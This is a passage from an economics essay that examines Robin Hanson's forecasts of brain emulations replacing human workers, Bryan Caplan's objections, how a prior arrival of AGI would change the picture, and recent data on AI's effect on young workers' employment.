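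Hanson calls these numbers conservative, and in some ways they are, since the model assumes that technology improves no faster after the switch than before. But it also assumes that factories can instantly produce any kind of capital and that capital never wears out. Another version, in which technology improves with experience, is too sensitive to α to be much use as a forecast. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 leaves no steady growth rate.

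### Why emulations might spread faster than software

In the simple model, every job becomes open to machines on the same day. Hanson also tried a version in which people's advantage over computers varies from job to job, and computers take the easiest jobs first. He assumed this advantage was three times as large for the job at the 75th percentile as for the one at the 25th. If computer prices halved every two years and output per person grew 22 percent a year, machines would go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years.

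His equations also give the time for other cases:

years = (ln 3 + ln r) / (q + d)

Here r is the ratio between the two jobs (three in his example) and q is the growth rate of output per person. The ln 3 appears because the human share of jobs falls to a third of what it was.

| Ratio r | Years, if output per person grows 22 percent a year | Years, if it grows 2 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
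| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 22 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 | 41 |

Average wages rise over the period only if output per person more than triples. In Hanson's four-year example, output per person grows about 2.2-fold, so wages fall by roughly a quarter.

Ordinary automation belongs near the bottom of the table. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, observes that computers have improved enormously while the rate at which they displace workers has stayed modest and fairly constant. His explanation is that jobs differ enormously in how much computing they need. (Recent AI models have weakened this pattern, since a single model can write software, translate and draft contracts.)

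Emulations would be among the fastest technologies to displace workers, because the same hardware could run a surgeon's mind or a clerk's. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson argues that emulations are so similar to people that if they are much better at some jobs, they will probably be better at nearly all of them. They would also fit into existing jobs, so firms wouldn't have to reorganise first, as they often do for new software.

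Employers would consider an emulation's cost as well as its ability. A specialist might earn $400 an hour and a call-centre worker in a poor country $10. An emulation just cheap enough to undercut the specialist would have to become 40 times cheaper to undercut the call-centre worker, which would take 11 to 21 years if computing costs halve every two to four years. Physical jobs would also require a robot body. If the emulation costs $4 an hour and the body $5 to $12, an hour of cleaning would cost two to four times as much as an hour of typing, and owners might still have to wait for factories to build enough robots. In the meantime, cheap digital labour would tend to raise the pay of people who build and repair things.

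Emulations would have to be much cheaper to finish displacing human workers than to start. In Angle Journal's *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson says emulations would quickly dominate once renting one cost substantially less than human subsistence wages. If subsistence is $2 an hour, the cost of an emulation would have to halve more than four times to fall there from a $40 wage, which would take 9 to 17 years. A hardware overhang could remove this wait, since emulations might then cost less than $2 an hour from the start.

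### Five years, ten years and monthly doubling

Hanson's estimates of the transition are all shorter than that. In his MIT interview, he said it could happen within five years. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he put it at ten years or less, after which the economy would double about every month for a year or two. Foresight Institute's *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023) reports that he still expected it to take less than a decade.

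These numbers come largely from two earlier transitions, to farming and to industry. By Hanson's figures, the forager economy doubled every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000, and the industrial economy every 15. Farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 67-fold. Applying the same factors to today's 15 years gives a doubling time of 3 to 12 weeks. In his book, Hanson gets one week to one month by this method and settles on a month. Each transition also took less than one doubling time of the economy before it, so the next should take less than 15 years.

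Two cases are weak evidence for the rule about doubling times. For farming, the rule implies only that the transition took less than 250,000 years, which hardly tests it. The rule also can't distinguish a five-year transition from a fifteen-year one. Neither case is a good guide to job losses, because people did the work in all three economies.

Hanson's other argument is theoretical. Today, each extra machine adds less than the last because there are too few workers to run them. If factories can make the workers too, labour and machines can grow together, limited by how fast factories can copy themselves. His book mentions 3D printers that make about half their own parts in three days. Even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in five weeks. But it would also need raw materials, power and a building, which take longer to produce.

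### Caplan's bottlenecks

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason like Hanson, calls monthly doubling of the economy Hanson's "single craziest claim". In a review on Econlib, he argues that zoning laws, natural resources and a shortage of good locations would all hold growth back. He adds that if emulations were bad at any crucial task, people would have to do it at their usual pace. He would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate.

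Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone could have said the same before farming or industry. He thinks obstacles delayed the start of both, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation would have a strong reason to remove the obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling would mean overcoming an accelerating series of bottlenecks.

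Caplan has the stronger argument about monthly doubling. If a power station takes a year to approve and build, an economy that doubles every month will be 4,096 times larger by the time it opens. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue more generally that essential things that are hard to improve may limit growth, however good we get at everything else.

Energy would become a problem very early. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled along with output, it would reach 1 percent of that sunlight after six doublings, and the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added so far. At one doubling a month, emulations would run out of room to grow in about half a year, unless they used far less energy per unit of output or moved off the planet. Hanson, by contrast, writes that they would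 have enormous room to grow before resources ran short.

But Caplan goes too far in the other direction when he says, in another Econlib post, that the world economy will never double in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, asked in the comments which bottleneck would prevent this however advanced the technology. That's a fair question, and listing the obstacles that slow growth today doesn't answer it.

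Workers could lose their wages without any of this growth. In Hanson's 2001 model, output doubles every 18 months, far more slowly than in his book, but wages halve every two years. Caplan himself seems to accept the fall in wages. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he agrees with Hanson that cheap machines that are nearly perfect substitutes for people would push pay down to subsistence.

### Volunteers, training and the law

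A shortage of volunteers to be scanned would slow displacement less than one might expect. Hanson thought that even a few emulations could spread from trade to trade, and their copies could learn different trades at the same time. A thousand copies would be enough for one to learn each occupation in the O*NET database. If the slowest occupation took five years to master, the delay would be five years.

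Caplan expects emulations to begin as slaves, because most people and courts wouldn't see them as human. Hanson objects in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Legal protection might therefore be needed to get any volunteers. It would also make emulations more expensive, since employers couldn't end a copy with a right to rest after an eight-hour shift.

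A minimum wage that covered emulations would protect low earners much more than high earners. If the minimum were $15 an hour, someone who earns $16 would lose almost nothing, while the contract lawyer's pay could still fall by 85 percent. Hanson expects employers to evade such laws by running hidden copies. Hiding them would be difficult at first, when each emulation might need 20,000 chips and its own large power supply, but much easier once the hardware for one fitted in a cupboard.

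Countries could also ban emulations. Hanson thinks that if most countries were cautious, the few that welcomed emulations would grow quickly and soon dominate the world, so only a very harsh global ban could keep human wages up. He has a point about digital work, because clients could buy legal advice from a data centre abroad. A ban on robot cleaners would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can see them. A handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips, so a few governments acting together might slow emulations everywhere without a world government.

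### Does delay make the change more sudden?

Hanson warned in 1994 that delaying emulation for political reasons could make its arrival more sudden and its rewards less equal, because computers would keep improving during the delay. After a ten-year ban, the same money could run 32 times as many copies on the first day if costs halved every two years, or about six times as many if they halved every four. The first few people to be emulated could then fill most jobs before anyone else had a chance.

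The argument holds for a ban on running emulations that are otherwise ready, if the ban ends all at once. A government could instead allow a fixed number of new copies each year, which would spread the change out for as long as the limit held. Delay also wouldn't build up an overhang if computing stopped getting cheaper, or if the same policy restricted chips.

Hanson expects, in a footnote about molecular manufacturing, that a delay in that technology would make the change less sudden, because ordinary factories would have more time to catch up. A delay in emulation could have the same effect. If ordinary software and robots took over many jobs in the meantime, emulations would have fewer left to take.

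### Living without wages

Hanson expects people to retire on what they own, since humans would start out owning the whole economy. But anyone without assets, insurance or charity could starve. How much a person would need depends on growth. Suppose she wants $40,000 a year without running down her savings, and her investments grow as fast as the economy. At 4.3 percent growth she needs about $930,000. At 45 percent she needs $89,000, and if the economy doubled every month, $5,000 would be enough. People with few savings would therefore do worst if wages fell as far as Hanson predicts while the economy grew only as fast as Caplan predicts.

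In 1994, Hanson suggested that people could trade part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. They would have to do this early, because investors won't pay much for wages they expect to vanish. He also preferred taxing emulations and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who lost out, but he doubted that politicians would manage to identify those people.

Mechanize's *Life after work* offers Qatar as an encouraging model. Migrants make up about 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, while citizens get most of the welfare benefits, including generous pensions. Mechanize is a company that wants to automate work, so it has an interest in the comparison. Much of Qatar's income also comes from natural gas. Still, the example shows that a small group can live well on other people's labour while it controls the state.

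Such control might not last. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, and about a hundred generations passed in one human year, the risk would be around 40 percent a year. His calculation assumes that the risk in each generation is independent and that emulations run about 1,000 times faster than human minds. For early emulations, running at no more than five times human speed, a hundred generations would take centuries. Hanson claims only "a reasonable hope" that emulations would leave retired humans in peace, partly because both would depend on the same laws and banks.

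### The jobs left over

Some paid work would probably survive even "full" displacement. Hanson expects human servants to become status symbols for the rich, and people might keep choosing some high-level policies. Voters might insist on human judges, and some patients on human nurses.

A small amount of work that only humans can do could support wages well. In a variation on his 2001 model, Hanson assumes that such services keep an exponent of 0.05 in the production equation, a fifth of labour's original 0.25. Output then doubles every 27 months in the long run, and wages eventually rise with it. With his other numbers, pay would halve in about two years as people crowded into these services, then return to its old level around two and a half years later. But wages would recover only if the owners of the new wealth kept spending about 5 percent of output on human company and service, and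 displaced workers would still have to get through the years before the recovery.

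## What happens to the order if artificial intelligence comes first?

Most people who have compared the two expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before a human emulation. AGI means AI that can do most mental work as well as people, without being a copy of anyone's brain. If AGI comes first, it will be doing most of the digital work in step 2 before any emulation exists, and whoever pays for an emulation will need a reason other than digital work.

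### How far ahead is AI?

The shortest recent timelines come from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its AI 2027 scenario. One of its milestones is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using it. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

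The group's November forecast is shorter still. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI development. They mean the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The group changed its forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. The group also published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, so the shift of about a year rests on rather uncertain evidence. Neither milestone is full AGI, since an AI could replace programmers and researchers and still be a poor negotiator.

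*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a camp that expects slower change, with AI spreading through the economy over several decades. It includes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Others in this camp, such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, think AI needs fundamentally new ideas that may not arrive soon. Hanson's forecast is slower than any of theirs. In an excerpt in MIT Technology Review, he expects emulation within roughly a century and expects ordinary robots to take two to four centuries to take over almost all jobs.

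An emulation of a trained worker is unlikely before the late 2040s, so on the fast AI forecasts, AI would arrive about twenty years earlier. On the slower forecasts, the two could arrive fairly close together. But slower AI progress wouldn't speed up neuroscience, and emulation comes clearly first only if Hanson is right about the pace of both.

### Hanson's case for brains

Hanson doesn't deny that computers will take many jobs before emulation arrives. He expects emulations to take a lot of them back.

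He argues on Overcoming Bias that an old technology survives longer when the new one's advantage varies more between uses. Asphalt carries nearly all the traffic that gravel roads might have carried, because it is better almost everywhere. Cars have replaced much less walking, because their advantage varies so much from trip to trip. Mental work is extremely varied, so computers should displace human minds slowly. But human hardware hardly improves, while computers get faster at everything at once. Emulation would remove that handicap by running brain software on the same chips.

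A simple model shows what this could do. For each task, let x measure how much useful work AI software gets from a unit of computing compared with a brain, in powers of ten. Suppose x follows a bell curve with mean m and a standard deviation of 2. If AI also gets h powers of ten more brain-equivalent computing per dollar than its competitor, it is cheaper wherever x + h is above zero. Its share of tasks is then

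share = Φ((m + h) / 2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Start with AI software that is on average a hundred times less efficient than a brain, so m = −2. The other numbers in the table are equally invented.

| Competitor | m | h | AI's share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, with hardware 10,000 times dearer | −2 | 4 | 84% |
| Emulations that use chips as efficiently as a brain uses its cells | −2 | 0 | 16% |
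| Emulations that waste 99.9 percent of the computing | −2 | 3 | 69% |
| The same emulations, after AI software improves 100-fold | 0 | 3 | 93% |

The second row is Hanson's "big reversion", in which emulations take back most of what people had lost. This depends on emulations using chips efficiently, which they probably wouldn't, because simulating every synapse may take about a thousand times as much arithmetic as the brain's useful thinking requires. The third row shows the result of that inefficiency. Hanson thinks his book would still be relevant even if emulations earned only 10 percent of world income at first. He put the chance that it would be a useful guide at 80 percent, up from "at least 5 percent" in the book itself.

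He also expected m to stay low, arguing that brain software is unusually well integrated, while programmers build theirs from separate modules. In his view, modular programs are smaller and quicker to write but decay faster, and matching the brain at what it does best would take unrealistically large investments for a long time. He called it "pretty crazy" to think that one team might "invent" AGI through a few key insights.

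Progress since then has supported the last claim more than the others. AI has improved through a long series of models from competing companies, much as Hanson would expect. But a single large network now handles many kinds of work, without a separately built module for each. In *Lena, or the road not taken*, an essay about a story in which companies put an uploaded man to work, Belkin points out that developers "grew" this ability from data, using methods close to those of 2000 at a much larger scale. The unrealistic investments have also appeared. Tawil notes that, by some measures, spending on data centres is larger relative to the economy than every past infrastructure boom except the railways.

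Human brains still had an advantage over AI in long, messy projects in early 2026. On GDPval, a set of work tasks that take professionals seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT 5.4's answers as good as or better than human ones 83 percent of the time. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects lasting several days, the best AI system tested by March completed 4.17 percent of projects to a human standard. Hanson's case is strongest for these longer projects, if AI stays bad at them until emulations arrive. Emulations could be decades away, and these scores predate the newest models.

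### A market that AI has already changed

If AGI comes first, the forecast order changes. AI does the digital work, then operates robots and purpose-built machines as far as its skills allow. The first emulation runs some time after this process starts, possibly after it has finished.

Cheaper computing would no longer be enough to make the emulation worth hiring. It closes the gap between an emulation and a person, because the person's wage doesn't fall with the price of chips. AI runs on the same chips as the emulation, though. If p is the price of a chip for an hour, an emulation needs 20,000 chips and a copy of a leading AI model needs 16, then

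emulation cost / AI cost = 20,000p / 16p = 1,250,

and p drops out. Future models may need more than 100 chips each, which would bring the ratio down to about 200. Even then the emulation would have to do 200 times as much useful work in an hour, or do something the AI can't.

The comparison looks worse for emulation when it is made for a single document. An AI model would use about 3,000 tokens (word fragments) to write a 2,000-word memo, which would cost 3 to 9 cents at early 2026 prices. An emulated lawyer who spent three hours on it would cost $120,000. AI might also have pushed down the human wage she has to beat. If that wage had fallen from $40 an hour to $4, the cost of running her would have to halve more than three extra times, which would take another 7 to 13 years, before she could undercut the remaining humans.

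An emulation without plasticity would be in a particularly bad position because it would share a limitation with present AI models, which don't learn lasting lessons from each day's work. Tawil reports this limitation as one of the patient camp's main reasons for doubting that these models can replace staff. The frozen lawyer would therefore suit the same short, separate jobs that AI does for cents. An emulation that could learn would offer employers something AI didn't, unless AI could also learn by then.

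Belkin concludes that there will probably never be economic demand for what simulated human brains can do. That is a bit too strong, since some buyers may want work from a particular person. A publisher might pay for more novels from a dead author even if AI wrote better ones. But this demand would be limited to the work of a few famous people, and it wouldn't displace many workers.

Other reasons to build emulations have little to do with jobs. Some people would pay to be scanned in the hope of surviving death. Schons wants emulations as scientific instruments, so researchers could test mental health treatments on a model first, or study how firing neurons give rise to a personality. He originally hoped emulation would help give AI human values, but says he is less sure of that now because AI is moving so fast.

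A worldwide pause on advanced AI could restore something closer to Hanson's order, provided it exempted emulation and began before AI had taken over most office work. The 2026 post that estimated an emulation would need 20,000 chips gives about a 1 percent chance that the world will both coordinate on such a pause and find emulations useful during it. A pause enforced by restricting chips would also restrict emulations.

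### How soon after AGI could an emulation run?

The same post estimates that a human emulation would take about a year or more after AGI arrived, or six months at the very optimistic end. The six-month estimate is based on simulations largely working, every stage succeeding at the first attempt, and somebody spending around $10 billion on equipment.

| Step | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
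|---|---|---|
| Tracing the wiring | Nearly all the proofreading | Processing about 10²¹ bytes of images |
| Finding the neurons' rules | Choosing experiments, improving simulations | Growing neurons, one to three months a batch |
| Testing on mice | Design and analysis | At least several months of scans and comparisons |
| Scanning a human brain | Planning and running the laboratory | Several weeks of chemistry, plus the imaging |

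Intelligence alone wouldn't be enough, because scanning a brain also takes physical work and equipment. Technicians or robots would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Each block would then spend four or five days soaking, setting, swelling and being stained, which would include about an hour and a half of handling. The handling would total 1.8 million hours, or a year's work for 900 people. Imaging the blocks in three months instead of a year would raise the number of fast microscopes needed from 16,000 to 64,000, and factories now make only a few hundred research microscopes of roughly this type a year.

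Finding the rules might take longer. In the most direct experiment, a laboratory grows a neuron, stimulates it, waits, and then destroys it to see what has changed. Each measurement costs roughly $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million in all, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs.

Researchers could also simulate the molecules inside a synapse, but this is currently far more expensive, at $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement even on efficient chips. This is probably where a very capable AI could help most, because it could invent cheaper simulation methods but couldn't make neurons mature much faster.

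Failures would stretch the schedule. If stage i takes time tᵢ and each attempt succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected total is

T = t₁/p₁ + t₂/p₂ + …

If every stage has an even chance of success, six months becomes a year on average, and if the chance is one in four, it becomes two years. A failed human scan would also need another volunteer. Faults that take time to appear would add further delay, because confirming that an emulated mouse's memory develops normally over six months requires watching a real mouse for six months.

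The estimate also assumes a superintelligent AI, well beyond AGI, that removes every obstacle except the physical ones. An AI about as good as today's best neuroscientists would still need the hands-on laboratory practice that Schons describes. Ethics approval might also take longer than the chemistry. A year is therefore better read as close to the minimum, counted from the decision to fund the work.

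Even so, this could bring the first emulation much earlier. If AGI arrived in 2028 and a rich backer started at once, an emulation in the early 2030s would be conceivable, more than a decade before Schons's optimistic date. But the hardware to run it would still be expensive. At the rates of progress assumed for the central case of 20,000 chips, the cost of an emulation doesn't fall to a $40 wage until between 2046 and 2067. AI that speeds up neuroscience without making chips cheaper would therefore lengthen the wait between the first emulation and an affordable one.

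### Has AI taken computer work first?

Present AI partly tests the claim that digital work is automated before physical work, because it too arrived without a robotic body. The best data come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do.

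Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has barely changed.

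Older workers show no comparable gap. Surveys that Brynjolfsson and his colleagues cite show nearly half of American workers using AI, yet employment across all ages still grew about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The predicted order seems to be beginning, but slowly.

However, the effect on workers seems to depend less on whether a job is digital or physical than on whether it relies on knowledge that people can write down and teach. Young workers' employment has grown more slowly in jobs that rely on such knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in jobs that depend on practice. When the team allowed for whether people could do a job from home, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.3 percentage points. Bank tellers and receptionists are highly exposed although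 they work on site, while therapists and lawyers can work remotely and are less exposed.

Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates, rather than AI, for the young workers' losses. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues answer that the gap is still 17.8 points after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and that it kept widening after rates peaked. Their measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss part of the effect on office work.

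Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI. The Stanford team applied their method as closely as it could to the payroll data and still found that AI exposure predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. Neither side has resolved this disagreement between the two datasets.

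Education is a harder problem for the AI explanation. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points, and in a second sample the gap falls to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. This might mean that something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, has hurt young graduates. It might equally mean that AI is best at what universities teach, and then the adjustment would remove part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

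The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a nationally representative government survey, and the margin of error for the smaller figure includes zero. However, SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute where Brynjolfsson is a fellow, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

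There is much less to report from physical work. Only about 4,000 humanoid robots went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, too few to show up in employment figures. Tawil says self-driving cars took more than two decades to become reliable. But the study can't properly compare the two kinds of work, because it measures exposure to language models, which can't do physical tasks. Physical jobs therefore fall into the less exposed groups almost by definition.

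Older machines automated physical work first. Mechanical looms put hand-weavers out of work in the early nineteenth century, long before anyone had automated a clerk's job. Digital work does not always come first in automation, but it is reasonable to expect that order from a general-purpose mind that has no body.

### Why emulations might follow a different pattern

AI's skills are more uneven than a person's. A model that drafts a good contract may fail at a freelance project that an ordinary designer finishes in a week. An emulation of that designer could do the whole project from the start, and with robotic hands she could also do physical tasks such as cooking.

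If AI comes first, good robots might already be on sale when emulations arrive, which could shorten the wait before emulations do physical work. AI needs both a capable body and the skill to use it, and developers have far more text to train it on than recordings of people fixing pipes. An emulated plumber would already know how to fix pipes and would need only a body and some practice with it. With good robots available, emulations would therefore probably move from office work to physical work faster than AI is doing now.

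The effect on different age groups could also reverse. So far AI seems to compete mainly with beginners, whose knowledge comes from courses and manuals, while experienced staff have been fairly safe. An employer choosing whom to copy would pick somebody with twenty years of practice, and the copy would have the same skills. Emulations would then threaten senior workers, unless AI had already learned to do their jobs.
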